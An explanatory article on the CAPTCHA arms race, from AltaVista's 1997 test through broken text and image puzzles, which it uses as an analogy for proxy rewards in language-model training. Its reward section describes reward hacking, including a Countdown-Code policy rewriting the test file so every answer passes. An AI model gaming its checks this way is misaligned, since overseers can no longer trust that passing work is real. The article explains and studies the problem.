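# The CAPTCHA arms race and what it implies for reward signals in AI training

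## What a CAPTCHA measures and why it is compared with a reward source

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that a person should pass and a program should fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites require one before actions that do little harm when a person performs them once but a lot when a program performs them thousands of times, such as opening an email account, voting in a poll or guessing a password. The visitor types distorted letters or picks the right photographs from a grid. A computer marks the answer, whereas the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 used a human judge, who had to work out which of two hidden parties was the machine.

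AI developers also depend on automatic scoring. During training, a language model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People compare CAPTCHAs with these procedures because CAPTCHAs provide a record of more than two decades of automatic scoring under pressure from solvers that kept improving.

### Beginnings at AltaVista and Yahoo

The first CAPTCHAs were meant to reduce bulk abuse of websites by programs. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista let anyone submit a web address for its index, and some people wrote programs that submitted addresses in bulk to push their own pages up the rankings. Andrei Broder, the company's chief scientist, and his colleagues added a test to the form, an image of randomly distorted letters that people could read but the text-recognition software of the day could not. Their patent, *Method for selectively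 restricting access to computer systems*, filed in April 1998, suggests using eight characters and a five-minute limit. It notes that people could still submit pages by hand, and aims to reduce the abuse to "a manageable trickle". Broder later said that this kind of spam had fallen by over 95%, according to *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002). At Yahoo, programs were joining chat rooms and pointing people to advertising sites. In September 2000 its chief scientist, Udi Manber, took the problem to Manuel Blum and his students at Carnegie Mellon University, who coined the name CAPTCHA and listed the requirements for such a test. It should be quick and easy for people, accept nearly all of them, reject nearly all programs, and hold out for many years, even against attackers who know exactly how it works.

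### The definitions of 2003

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, replaced that list of wishes with definitions of the kind cryptographers use. They point out that nobody can prove outright that no program can pass a test that people pass, because the human brain is, mechanically speaking, a program that passes it. One can only show that passing would require solving another problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Cryptographers argue the same way when they base a cipher's security on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

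The test, written V, is a program that exchanges messages with a test-taker and always ends by accepting or rejecting. A test-taker's *success* over V is its pass rate, meaning the probability that V accepts, given the random choices on both sides. The test-taker may know everything about V except the random choices V makes during that test, such as which word it picks and how it distorts the letters. A test that works only because its designers keep a database or a piece of code secret therefore does not qualify as a CAPTCHA.

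The test V is *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people must each pass more than 90% of the time. Only trials with people can establish this, and the results may differ between groups. Colour-blind people, for instance, may do badly on a test that relies on colour.

An *AI problem* consists of a set S of instances, a probability distribution D over them, and a function f that gives the right answer to each. If the task is reading distorted words, S is the set of distorted images, D sets how often each one appears, and f gives the word in each image. Some fraction of humanity must be able to answer correctly with probability above a level δ. A program *(δ, τ)-solves* the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and always finishes within time τ. The problem is *(δ,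 τ)-hard* at a given date if no existing program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.

Under the last definition, which combines the earlier ones, V is an *(α, β, η)-captcha* if it is (α, β)-human executable and if any program with a success over V greater than η can be used as a component in a second program that (δ, τ)-solves some hard AI problem. The threshold η is the limit on how well programs are expected to do. Anyone whose program exceeds it can, with some extra work, solve a problem that the field had thought it could not yet solve.

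In some CAPTCHAs, the test and the AI problem are the same task, so a program that passes often enough has already solved the problem. In one that von Ahn and colleagues call PIX, the computer picks an image, distorts it, and accepts the test-taker if they name what the image shows before time runs out.

Another of their tests, MATCHA, needs a real proof. The test-taker sees a picture next to a distorted picture and must say whether the second is a version of the first. A program that does this well can be used on a harder problem, identifying an unknown distorted picture. One can pair the unknown picture with every picture in the collection, keep those for which the program answers "yes", and choose one of them at random. If the collection holds N pictures and the program passes MATCHA with probability η, this method finds the right picture with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).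 For a collection of 1,000 pictures, that guarantees an accuracy of about one in three if the program passes 99.9% of the time, but less than half of one per cent if it passes 90% of the time. A website would regard MATCHA as broken in either case, but in the second the proof establishes almost nothing about the harder problem.

### The claim that either outcome is a gain

The paper's best-known argument follows from these definitions. If nobody writes a program that passes, websites have a working way to tell people from programs. If somebody does, a useful AI problem has been solved. The paper notes that breaking a cipher has no comparable benefit, because fast methods of factoring are useful mainly for breaking ciphers. It also acknowledges that CAPTCHAs were likely to be broken in the long run, since many AI researchers thought that every hard AI problem would eventually be solved. A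 website could then switch to a different problem, because a CAPTCHA has to hold only while a visitor answers it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

The argument works only where passing the test requires solving the AI problem. There was no proof that this was true of Yahoo's distorted words, as the authors acknowledged when they discussed an early program that could read them. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of twenty years of these tests, describes attacks that avoid the AI problem by exploiting weaknesses in a particular design. Such attacks defeat the website's test without advancing AI research.

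Even a genuine solution leaves the website worse off, though it benefits AI research. The site must find another task that people can do and programs cannot, and each success leaves fewer such tasks. According to *Robot Visions* (2026), image challenges no longer distinguish people from programs.

### How much a pass is worth

The 2003 definitions set a minimum pass rate for people (β) and a maximum for programs (η). In practice, a website owner wants to know how much a pass should raise confidence that the visitor is a person. That depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the human pass rate divided by the program pass rate.

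Suppose people pass a CAPTCHA 90% of the time. If programs pass 1% of the time, a person is 90 times as likely to pass as a program. That ratio falls to 2.25 if programs pass 40% of the time. If programs also pass 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, and a pass gives no information about whether a person or a program made the attempt.

What the ratio means in practice depends on who is knocking at the door, because it multiplies the odds that held before the test:

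| Program pass rate | Likelihood ratio | People among those who pass, if 1 attempt in 2 is human | People among those who pass, if 1 attempt in 10 is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 69.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

The last column is more realistic for a site under attack. Von Ahn and colleagues describe a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT ran competing voting programs. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. With traffic like that and a ratio of 2.25, programs would cast most of the accepted votes.

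Every change in the table comes from the programs. The test and the rate at which people pass it are the same in every row, so an owner who tracked only that rate would see no change as the test became worthless.

A site can widen the gap between people and programs by requiring more than one pass. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time, while people who pass 90% of the time do so 81% of the time. The ratio of human to program pass rates rises from 9 to 81, but the site turns away nearly one person in five. It can avoid most of that loss by requiring some number of passes out of a longer series. Repetition achieves nothing if there is no gap, but the paper proves that any gap, however small, is enough to start from. In its bound, the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the gap between β and η, so half the gap means four times the rounds.

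### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a score instead of worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that chooses "on" or "off" for each temperature is the *policy*. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials the choices that lead to reward become more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

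Suppose the thermometer hangs directly above the heater. The owner wants a warm room, but the reward depends on the thermometer's reading. The score that training uses, which here comes from the reading, is the *proxy reward*, and the quality it stands in for, the warmth of the room, is the *true reward*. A policy can earn the full proxy reward by keeping the air around the thermometer at 70°F while the far side of the room stays cold. Behaviour that earns the proxy reward without producing the quality it stands in for is an *exploit*.

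When the program in training is a language model, the model is the policy, a prompt replaces the temperature, and the action is usually a whole answer. No instrument measures the quality of an answer as a thermometer measures temperature, so the developers need a *reward source*, which is whatever scores the policy's outputs. People can score them, but a training run generates so many answers that live human feedback would be too expensive, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and train a *reward model* to predict them.

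The standard reward model gives each answer a number. If one answer's number is higher than another's by d, the model estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. These numbers are estimates from a finite sample of comparisons, but training optimizes for them as if they were the goal.

Reward models are one of several kinds of proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also covers fixed rules that compare a final answer with a known solution, and AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade outputs.

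The thermometer problem can arise even when a fixed rule checks arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small task. The policy receives several numbers and a target, and must reach the target with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. It writes the expression into one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. Because the policy can edit both files, it can also change the target to something easier or rewrite the test so that every answer succeeds. *Countdown-Code* defines reward hacking as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0.

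### The question

A website's operator cannot see who is typing, so the site accepts or rejects visitors' answers to a puzzle. A developer cannot inspect the quality of millions of outputs, so a reward source accepts or rejects them, or grades them to much the same effect. Both tests use what the solver produces as evidence of something they cannot check directly, which is whether the visitor is human or the output is good. The likelihood ratio also has a counterpart for reward sources, which is the share of good outputs accepted divided by the share of bad outputs accepted. Both ratios depend on the population of solvers as well as the test, so a change in the solvers alone can change them.

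The comparison has limits, notably that a developer controls the policy while a website does not control its visitors. Still, both fields face the question of what happens when the solver improves but the test does not.

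## Distorted text and the programs that learned to read it

For years most CAPTCHAs relied on the fact that people could read letters that a designer had bent, crossed with lines or pushed together, while programs could read only clean print. Between 2003 and 2017 researchers gradually developed programs that could read the distorted letters too. Websites changed their puzzles after many of these attacks, but every change had to keep the letters readable for people, whose ability to read them was not improving.

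### Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy

Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon designed two early text puzzles. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used on its sign-up page, shows one distorted English word on a textured background. Gimpy shows ten words in overlapping pairs, and the visitor has to name three of them.

Mori and Malik (2003), in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, attacked both. Their programs describe a shape by taking a point on its edge and recording roughly where the rest of the edge lies. This description changes little when a letter bends, so a program can match it against stored descriptions of clean letters. The first program looked for likely letters, joined them from left to right, and discarded any string that could not be one of the 561 words in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary. It named the right word in 158 of 191 images (83%). A second program compared whole words and got 176 right (92%).

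The overlapping words in Gimpy hide so much of each letter that even a person can rarely identify a letter on its own. Mori and Malik therefore used the whole-word method on Gimpy. They tried only 24 images, and the method found three correct words in eight of them (33%). A year later, Moy and colleagues raised the pass rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*.

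The reactions fit the argument that either outcome is a gain. According to *Up to the Challenge*, an article about the attack, Blum was delighted, particularly because the technique was general. Manber, at Yahoo, liked the result as an academic but said that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". In August 2004 Yahoo introduced a second version of its puzzle, with random letters and digits crossed by lines and arcs. Attackers could no longer use a dictionary to narrow down the answer.

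### Why one success in a hundred counts as a break

Mori and Malik considered a program's 33% pass rate enough to make Gimpy useless, although the same rate would be poor for a person. A person loses time and patience on each failed attempt, but a program loses almost nothing. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard (2004) set the limit for a program's success rate at 0.01%, or one success in 10,000 attempts. They based it on the cost of an automatic attempt divided by the cost of having a person solve the puzzle. Above that limit, an attacker saves money by using a program.

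Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, warn that a puzzle may fail to stop programs even if people pass it 90% of the time and programs only 1%. Suppose that in one week 1,000 people each try the puzzle once on a sign-up page, and a program tries it a million times. A person is 90 times as likely to pass on each attempt, but the program makes 1,000 times as many attempts, so the page admits 900 people and gives the program 10,000 accounts.

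The limit of 0.01% proved hard to meet. A program that ignores the image and types a random word from EZ-Gimpy's dictionary passes once in 561 attempts, which is 18 times the limit. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) considered the limit too ambitious for this reason and called a puzzle design broken once a program answered 1% correctly. They counted only the puzzles the program chose to answer, because an attacker can skip those on which the program has low confidence. They also recommended testing on at least 1,000 new puzzles, so that a program could not reach 1% by luck on one or two easy ones.

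### Finding the letters is harder than recognising them

Chellapilla and Simard, who worked at Microsoft, split the task of reading a puzzle into two steps. The program first separates the image into pieces that each hold one letter, then recognises the letter in each piece. They wrote separation rules by hand for six designs and trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise the letters. If a program separates a puzzle correctly with probability s and recognises each letter with probability r, its pass rate on a puzzle of n letters is s × rⁿ.

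| Design | Puzzles separated correctly (s) | Letters recognised (r) | Average length (n) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

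The network recognised 82% to 96% of letters, depending on the design. The success rate for separating letters varied far more, from 10% to 95%, and accounts for most of the difference between weak and strong puzzles. Google's letters often touched, which defeated the simple separation rules nine times out of ten. Yahoo's redesign stopped using dictionary words, which blocked attacks like Mori and Malik's, but this program had never used a dictionary and passed the new version more often than the old one.

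Separating the letters is harder because a program has to reject everything that is not a letter, including halves of letters, joined pairs and stray lines. There are far more such shapes than any set of training examples can cover. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A program that finds 20 candidate shapes in an eight-letter puzzle has 125,970 ways to choose eight of them.

Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft then compared people with a neural network in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005). They showed 44 office workers single letters under the same distortions that they gave to the network, which did as well as the people or better in all seven experiments. It still recognised over 96% of letters under the strongest rippling of their outlines, whereas people began to do poorly at weaker settings. The network had trained on 90,000 examples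 of each kind of distortion and the people had not practised, but visitors to a website have not practised either. Distorting single letters more heavily would therefore shut out people before programs.

Microsoft concluded that a puzzle's letters should be hard to separate. It scattered arcs among the letters of its own puzzle, so that a program would have to tell the arcs from real letters. In a trial of two such designs, people typed about 90% of the letters correctly. Chellapilla and colleagues considered this very high, but a visitor must get all eight letters right. If errors were independent, a visitor who typed 91% of letters correctly would pass less than half the time. Errors probably cluster in a few difficult puzzles, which would make the real pass rate higher.

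### Crowding the letters together

*A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2008) showed that a program could remove the arcs by using regular differences between them and the letters. Arcs tended to be small, lay near the edge of the image, and never enclosed a hole as an A or an 8 does. Every puzzle also contained exactly eight characters, so the program could work out when two were stuck together and cut the joined shape in half.

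The attack correctly separated the letters in 92% of 500 new puzzles, taking about a twelfth of a second for each. Yan and El Ahmad did not build the recognition stage, so they estimated an overall pass rate of 61% by assuming 95% accuracy per letter, a rate that Microsoft's researchers had already achieved on harsher distortions. Microsoft had designed the puzzle to hold automated attacks to a 0.01% pass rate. By the same kind of estimate, a variant of the attack would have passed Yahoo's puzzle about 60% of the time but Google's only 9%.

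Google's puzzle had no arcs or lines and relied on crowding the letters together. Yan and El Ahmad recommended that approach, which Yahoo had already adopted in March 2008. One flaw in Yahoo's version was that the width of the text revealed the number of letters, and the researchers estimated that a program could pass it 26% of the time.

Crowding also led people to make a new kind of error. When letters touch, "cl" can look like "d", and "rn" like "m". Yan and El Ahmad found such ambiguities in 6% of Google's puzzles and about 10% of Yahoo's new ones. Even a careful reader can fail these puzzles, because the site accepts only one of the two plausible readings.

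Three years later Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell tested 15 designs from popular websites and broke 13. Their program passed the weakest, from the file-sharing site Megaupload, 93% of the time. Much of its success came from clues that had little to do with reading. eBay crowded its characters but always used six digits of similar width, so the program could guess where to separate them and passed 43% of the time. The technology news site Slashdot used real words, and a spelling check raised the program's pass rate from 24% to 35%.

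The program failed completely only on the puzzles from Google and reCAPTCHA, a service that supplies CAPTCHAs to other websites. Google varied the number and size of the letters, so the program had no basis for guessing where to cut between them. Bursztein and colleagues advised other sites to do the same. The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011) reported that some sites, including the news site Digg, had switched to reCAPTCHA since the tests.

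### Reading without separating first

The advice assumed that a program must separate the letters before it can recognise them. Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014) dropped that assumption in *The End is Nigh*. Their program proposes many possible cuts, scores how closely each piece resembles a known letter, and chooses the sequence of pieces with the best overall score. A wrong cut usually produces pieces that don't resemble any letter, so recognition helps the program separate the letters.

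The researchers trained the program the same way for each design, on well under 1,000 puzzles, without changing its settings. It solved Yahoo's puzzle 5% of the time, reCAPTCHA's 22%, Wikipedia's 28% and eBay's 51%. An earlier attack written specifically for reCAPTCHA had solved that puzzle 40% of the time but could not solve CNN's at all, while the new program solved CNN's 51% of the time. This was worse for defenders than a high score on one design, because a site could no longer escape the attack by switching to a different arrangement of lines and letters.

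Two redesigns during the study illustrate the problem. Between 2011 and 2013 reCAPTCHA made its distortions more aggressive, but the program's pass rate fell only from 22.7% to 22.3%. The Chinese search engine Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the pass rate rose from 39% to 55%. Bursztein and colleagues have since added a note to the web page for their 2011 paper, warning that its attacks and design advice are obsolete.

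Deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of processing, soon did much better. In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google published *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery*, which describes a network that reads house numbers in photographs. It locates, separates and recognises the characters together, and was trained on millions of images, according to *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs Based on Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Network* (2020). The same approach transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. *The End is Nigh* suggests that such networks may have a substantial advantage over people on text puzzles.

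If an attacker's network needs a very large training set, a site can still delay the attacker by changing its fonts or distortions, because the attacker then has to collect and label new examples. Dileep George and colleagues reduced that delay in 2017 with *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs*. Their program learns the shape of each letter from a few clean examples, and interprets a crowded image as a set of letters that partly cover one another. It passed reCAPTCHA's text puzzles 66.6% of the time, which is well below the deep network's result but far above the 1% that an attacker needs.

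### The cost to people

Researchers measured how well programs solved these puzzles, but few had checked how well people did. Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010), in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, gave puzzles from popular websites to paid workers. Three people shown the same image all typed the same answer only 71% of the time on average. If people made errors independently and never made the same one, each person would be right about 89% of the time.

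The puzzles came from live websites without an answer key, so the researchers could only estimate accuracy, and they chose an optimistic estimate. The 2011 study repeats some of the results. People solved about 93% of eBay's puzzles, but only 72 to 75% of reCAPTCHA's. Of the five designs listed there, reCAPTCHA was the only one that programs could not break, and it was also the hardest for people. This comparison is not conclusive, because people solved 93% of the imitation reCAPTCHA puzzles that the researchers generated. Either the imitations were easier or the estimate for the originals was too low.

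*The End is Nigh* describes a more controlled test. The researchers generated puzzles of six random letters and moved the letters closer together one pixel at a time, from just touching to an overlap of seven pixels. Paid workers attempted 2,000 puzzles at each of the eight spacings, and the program attempted puzzles at the same spacings. Both pass rates fell as the letters moved closer together, and the difference between them was too small to tell people from programs reliably. By the time crowding alone had brought the program's pass rate close to zero, fewer than 20% of people would pass. The likelihood ratio could still be high at that point because almost no programs get through, but the test would be impractical for a business because it would turn away more than four in five customers.

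Longer puzzles did not solve the problem either. Adding letters, like requiring several passes in a row, helps only while people are more accurate than programs. Once programs are more accurate, each extra letter lowers the human pass rate faster than the program's. In the same study, each extra letter also added almost a second to people's solving time.

Larger alphabets had a similar drawback. According to the 2011 study, people solved 98% of puzzles made of digits, but 82% of those that mixed digits with capital and small letters. A program needed only a few dozen more training examples to cope with the larger set. In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues had described a "sweet spot" of puzzles easy enough for people and hard enough for programs, and predicted that it would shrink as programs improved and people did not.

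### Text puzzles in 2026

Image puzzles had replaced most text CAPTCHAs by 2021, according to *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021). *Diff-CAPTCHA* (2023) reports that in 2021 a program passed various text designs more than 96% of the time.

Some designers have tried alphabets that fewer programs can read. *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026) describes a test of six designs, with 1,000 puzzles each, against eight pre-trained models for reading Bengali. No model solved a single puzzle, and the best recognised just under 20% of the characters. This is weak evidence of security, because standard text-recognition software also failed on the English puzzles of 2004, which researchers broke as soon as they trained a network on the puzzles themselves.

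Attackers no longer need a specialised program to solve text CAPTCHAs in the Latin alphabet. *HLL*, a June 2026 benchmark by Song, Su and colleagues, tests general-purpose AI models on CAPTCHAs in a browser. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 100% of its text puzzles. Grok 4 solved 97.75%, and three weaker models solved between 42% and 83%.

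## Photograph puzzles and image recognition

Once programs could read distorted letters, designers looked for a visual task on which people had a bigger lead over programs. Recognising the subject of an ordinary photograph seemed a good candidate, because almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog at a glance. But the question about each photograph usually has a yes-or-no answer, so a blind guess is right half the time. Designers therefore asked about many photographs at once.

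### Asirra

*Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) describes a Microsoft puzzle of the same name. It shows 12 photographs of cats and dogs, and the visitor has to pick out all the cats. In user studies, people passed 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds.

A puzzle like this needs a huge supply of photographs with known answers. Microsoft got three million from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for stray animals, and in return put an "adopt me" link beneath each picture. People at animal shelters had already sorted the animals. The size of the collection mattered because anyone who obtained the labeled photographs could look up the answers. Asirra therefore did not meet the strict 2003 definition, which rules out tests that depend on a secret database.

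The designers expected programs to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing. Flipping a coin for each of the 12 photographs solves one puzzle in 4,096, so they were presumably also counting on extra safeguards. They estimated that a program would solve a single puzzle about 0.2% of the time. This estimate appears to come from an informal poll, mentioned in a description of the photographs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Computer vision experts had said in the poll that a program would struggle to exceed 60% accuracy per photograph without a major advance. At 60%, a program gets all 12 right once in 459 attempts, or 0.2% of the time.

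*Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) describes a program that told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy, without a major advance in image recognition. The program learned from labelled examples which colours and textures tend to go with each animal. If its errors are independent, it solves a whole 12-photo puzzle with probability 0.827¹², or about 10%.

The same calculation shows how the puzzle's value depends on accuracy per photograph, if people continue to pass 99.6% of the time:

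| Program's accuracy per photograph | Program's pass rate on 12 photographs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 4,080 |
| 60% | 0.2% | 458 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 72 |
| 82.7% | 10% | 9.7 |
| 90% | 28% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 89% | 1.1 |

Asking about 12 photographs makes a weak test strong as long as programs are not much better than chance. But it also turns a small proportional gain in accuracy per photograph into a gain roughly 12 times as large in the pass rate. Another version of Golle's abstract gives an accuracy of 80.6%, which implies a pass rate of 7.5%. The accuracy in the 82.7% version is about two percentage points higher, which raises the pass rate by more than a third.

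Microsoft could have responded by showing more photographs. Showing 25 would bring the pass rate of a program with 82.7% accuracy below 1%, at about twice the effort for people. Bringing the pass rate of a program with 99% accuracy below 1% too would take 459 photographs, which could take a person 19 minutes at Asirra's pace.

Golle also examined two safeguards that the designers had proposed. One gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and he advised against it because it weakened the puzzle considerably. His program gets all 12 photographs right 10% of the time, but makes at most one mistake 36% of the time. People rarely make even one mistake, so partial credit mostly helps programs. The other safeguard limited repeated attempts, and Golle thought it could keep Asirra both usable and secure.

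That judgement depended on accuracy staying near the level he had reached. In 2013 Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, made the cat-and-dog task a public competition (BigDATAwire, 2013). Anyone could then train a program on a sample of Asirra's photographs.

### The reCAPTCHA picture grid

In 2014 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which shows a grid of photographs to visitors its background checks have not cleared. The published success rates of programs on this grid are 71% of individual puzzles in 2016, 100% of sessions in 2024 and 92.6% of sessions in 2026. A session counts as a success if the program eventually gets through, sometimes after many puzzles, so the three figures do not form a trend.

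*I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) studied a version in which the visitor saw a sample picture, usually with a hint such as "wine", and had to choose the similar pictures from nine candidates. The paper's program sent the pictures to an image-tagging service, which returned words describing each one, and then chose the pictures whose words best matched the hint. It solved 70.78% of 2,235 live puzzles, taking about 19 seconds each.

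Image recognition accounts for only part of that result. The service usually accepted answers with one wrong choice, and 74% of puzzles had exactly two correct pictures, so the program always chose three to get an extra guess. In a simulation on 700 saved puzzles, the best tagging service passed 61.2% with this leniency, but found the exact answer to only 40.2%. Pictures also recurred, with one sample picture appearing in 92 of the 700 puzzles, so the researchers labelled 3,000 pictures by hand and had the program look for repeats. Using this collection and software on the researchers' own computer, with no online service, the program passed 41.57%.

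The same approach passed 83.5% of 200 Facebook puzzles, partly because Facebook's wrong answers were unrelated to the right ones. reCAPTCHA, by contrast, might surround a glass of wine with other food and drink. Drawing random lines over reCAPTCHA's pictures cut the pass rate to 16%, but Sivakorn and colleagues considered this a temporary defence because programs can learn to remove lines. After they reported their findings, Google changed the puzzles and the background checks.

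By 2024 the grid took two main forms. One shows nine separate photographs, which the service may replace as the visitor clicks on them. The other divides a single photograph into 16 squares, and the visitor selects every square that contains part of an object, such as a motorcycle. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) took a publicly available recognition model and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled pictures of the 13 kinds of object that the puzzles used. For the divided photographs they used a related model without further training. It could outline only nine of the 13 kinds, so their program skipped puzzles about the other four.

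Their model named the object in a picture correctly 82.4% of the time. The 100% success rate means that every run in the later experiments passed. It excludes an initial setup in which the service stopped accepting the program after about 20 runs, and the researchers gave up after nearly 200 puzzles in a row. In the later setups, the program needed an average of 19 puzzles per pass at worst and 2.7 at best. The recognition models stayed the same throughout, but the average fell as the browser came to resemble an ordinary person's, and fell furthest when it carried a real user's browsing history.

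Plesner and colleagues also concluded that people and programs needed a similar number of puzzles. Their human data came from one person, who needed 3.5 on average against the program's 2.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The service also gave the person and the program different mixes of puzzles, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

*Robot Visions* is a better test of recognition because each session started in a fresh browser with no history or Google account. It used free models that run on a laptop and had not been trained on CAPTCHA pictures. For separate photographs, one model checked whether each matched "a photo of" the object more closely than "a photo of something else". For a single photograph divided into squares, another model drew a box around the object and selected the squares that the box covered.

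On saved puzzles scored against a person's answers, the program got 58% of the grids of separate photographs and 43.5% of the divided photographs exactly right. If errors are independent, 58% on grids of nine photographs implies about 94% accuracy on each photograph, which would be enough to solve almost half of Asirra's puzzles. General-purpose AI models do better on the separate photographs.

In live use, the program passed 463 of 500 sessions (92.6%), typically after three puzzles and about a minute. The live service probably accepted some answers that the answer key would have marked wrong, and it allowed repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 43.5% chance of success, a program will succeed at least once in five attempts about 94% of the time. Even Golle's program, which had a 10% pass rate, would solve at least one Asirra puzzle almost 90% of the time if it had 20 attempts.

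The remaining failures are harder to explain. Nearly all the failed sessions reached the researchers' limit of 20 puzzles, which they attribute to the service still flagging the browser as suspicious. Twenty wrong answers in a row would indeed be extremely unlikely at 43.5% accuracy. They also attribute failures to the divided photographs, because sessions in which these made up at least half the puzzles succeeded only 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 99.5% for sessions with none. Part of that difference may arise because longer sessions are more likely to include a divided photograph.

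### Visitors' answers as labels

Recognition programs learn from pictures that people have labelled, and people label pictures whenever they solve these puzzles. There is good evidence that some CAPTCHAs collected these labels, but much weaker evidence for the claim that the labels trained the programs that beat CAPTCHAs.

The original purpose of reCAPTCHA was to collect labels. According to *reCaptcha*, the *Science* paper that described the service, text-recognition software failed on about 20% of the words in old, faded print. Paying people to transcribe them was too expensive for most books. The puzzle therefore showed two words. One had a known answer, which the service used to decide whether the visitor passed. Software had failed to read the other. Each visitor's reading of that word counted as one point, and the readings of two text-recognition programs counted as half a point each.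 The service accepted a reading once it had 2.5 points. More than 40,000 websites used the puzzle. Later versions showed house numbers from Google's street photographs, and visitors' answers helped to improve Google Maps.

It is less certain how much the service used the picture grid for labelling. Sivakorn and colleagues occasionally passed after choosing two right and two wrong pictures, though the service was usually stricter. They suggested that some pictures had no known answer and that the service was using visitors to label them, as it had with words. The inference is reasonable, but careless marking could have produced the same result.

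Many of the grid's pictures show traffic, and Plesner and colleagues mention the suspicion that the answers helped train self-driving cars. In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied this and said the company used the answers only to improve Google Maps. With either use, visitors would have been helping to build image-recognition systems, but not necessarily programs that solve CAPTCHAs.

The published attacks on the grid did not depend on visitors' answers. Sivakorn and colleagues used existing tagging services and labelled their own collection of pictures. Plesner and colleagues used 11,774 labelled pictures from a public collection and added others from the puzzles, for which a program suggested labels and people corrected them. One of the models in *Robot Visions* had learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. Shelter workers had labelled Asirra's photographs before any visitor saw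 them. The puzzles did help attackers by supplying pictures and showing which few objects a program had to recognise.

The circumstantial case is stronger for house numbers. Google was already collecting people's readings of them through reCAPTCHA when its researchers published their house-number network in 2013, and the same approach went on to read reCAPTCHA's hardest text. This makes it plausible that visitors' answers trained the network, but does not establish it.

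### Time and accuracy

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) tested reCAPTCHA v2 on people who did not know they were in a study, whereas laboratory studies of CAPTCHAs usually recruit people who do. The researchers added it to the real account system of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine, and for 13 months in 2022 and 2023, users had to pass it to create an account or recover a password. The researchers told users about the study only afterwards, with the approval of the university's ethics board. They analysed 9,141 sessions and identified 3,625 different people among them.

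The average session took 3.53 seconds. The researchers estimate averages of 1.85 seconds for visitors who only had to tick a box and 10.3 seconds for those who also faced a picture grid. They could not see which sessions included a grid, but Google's summary showed that about 80% did not, so they assumed that these were the fastest 80%. The times fall into two groups, with few sessions near the five-second dividing line, which supports the assumption. Still, this method counts anyone who was slow to tick the box as having solved a grid.

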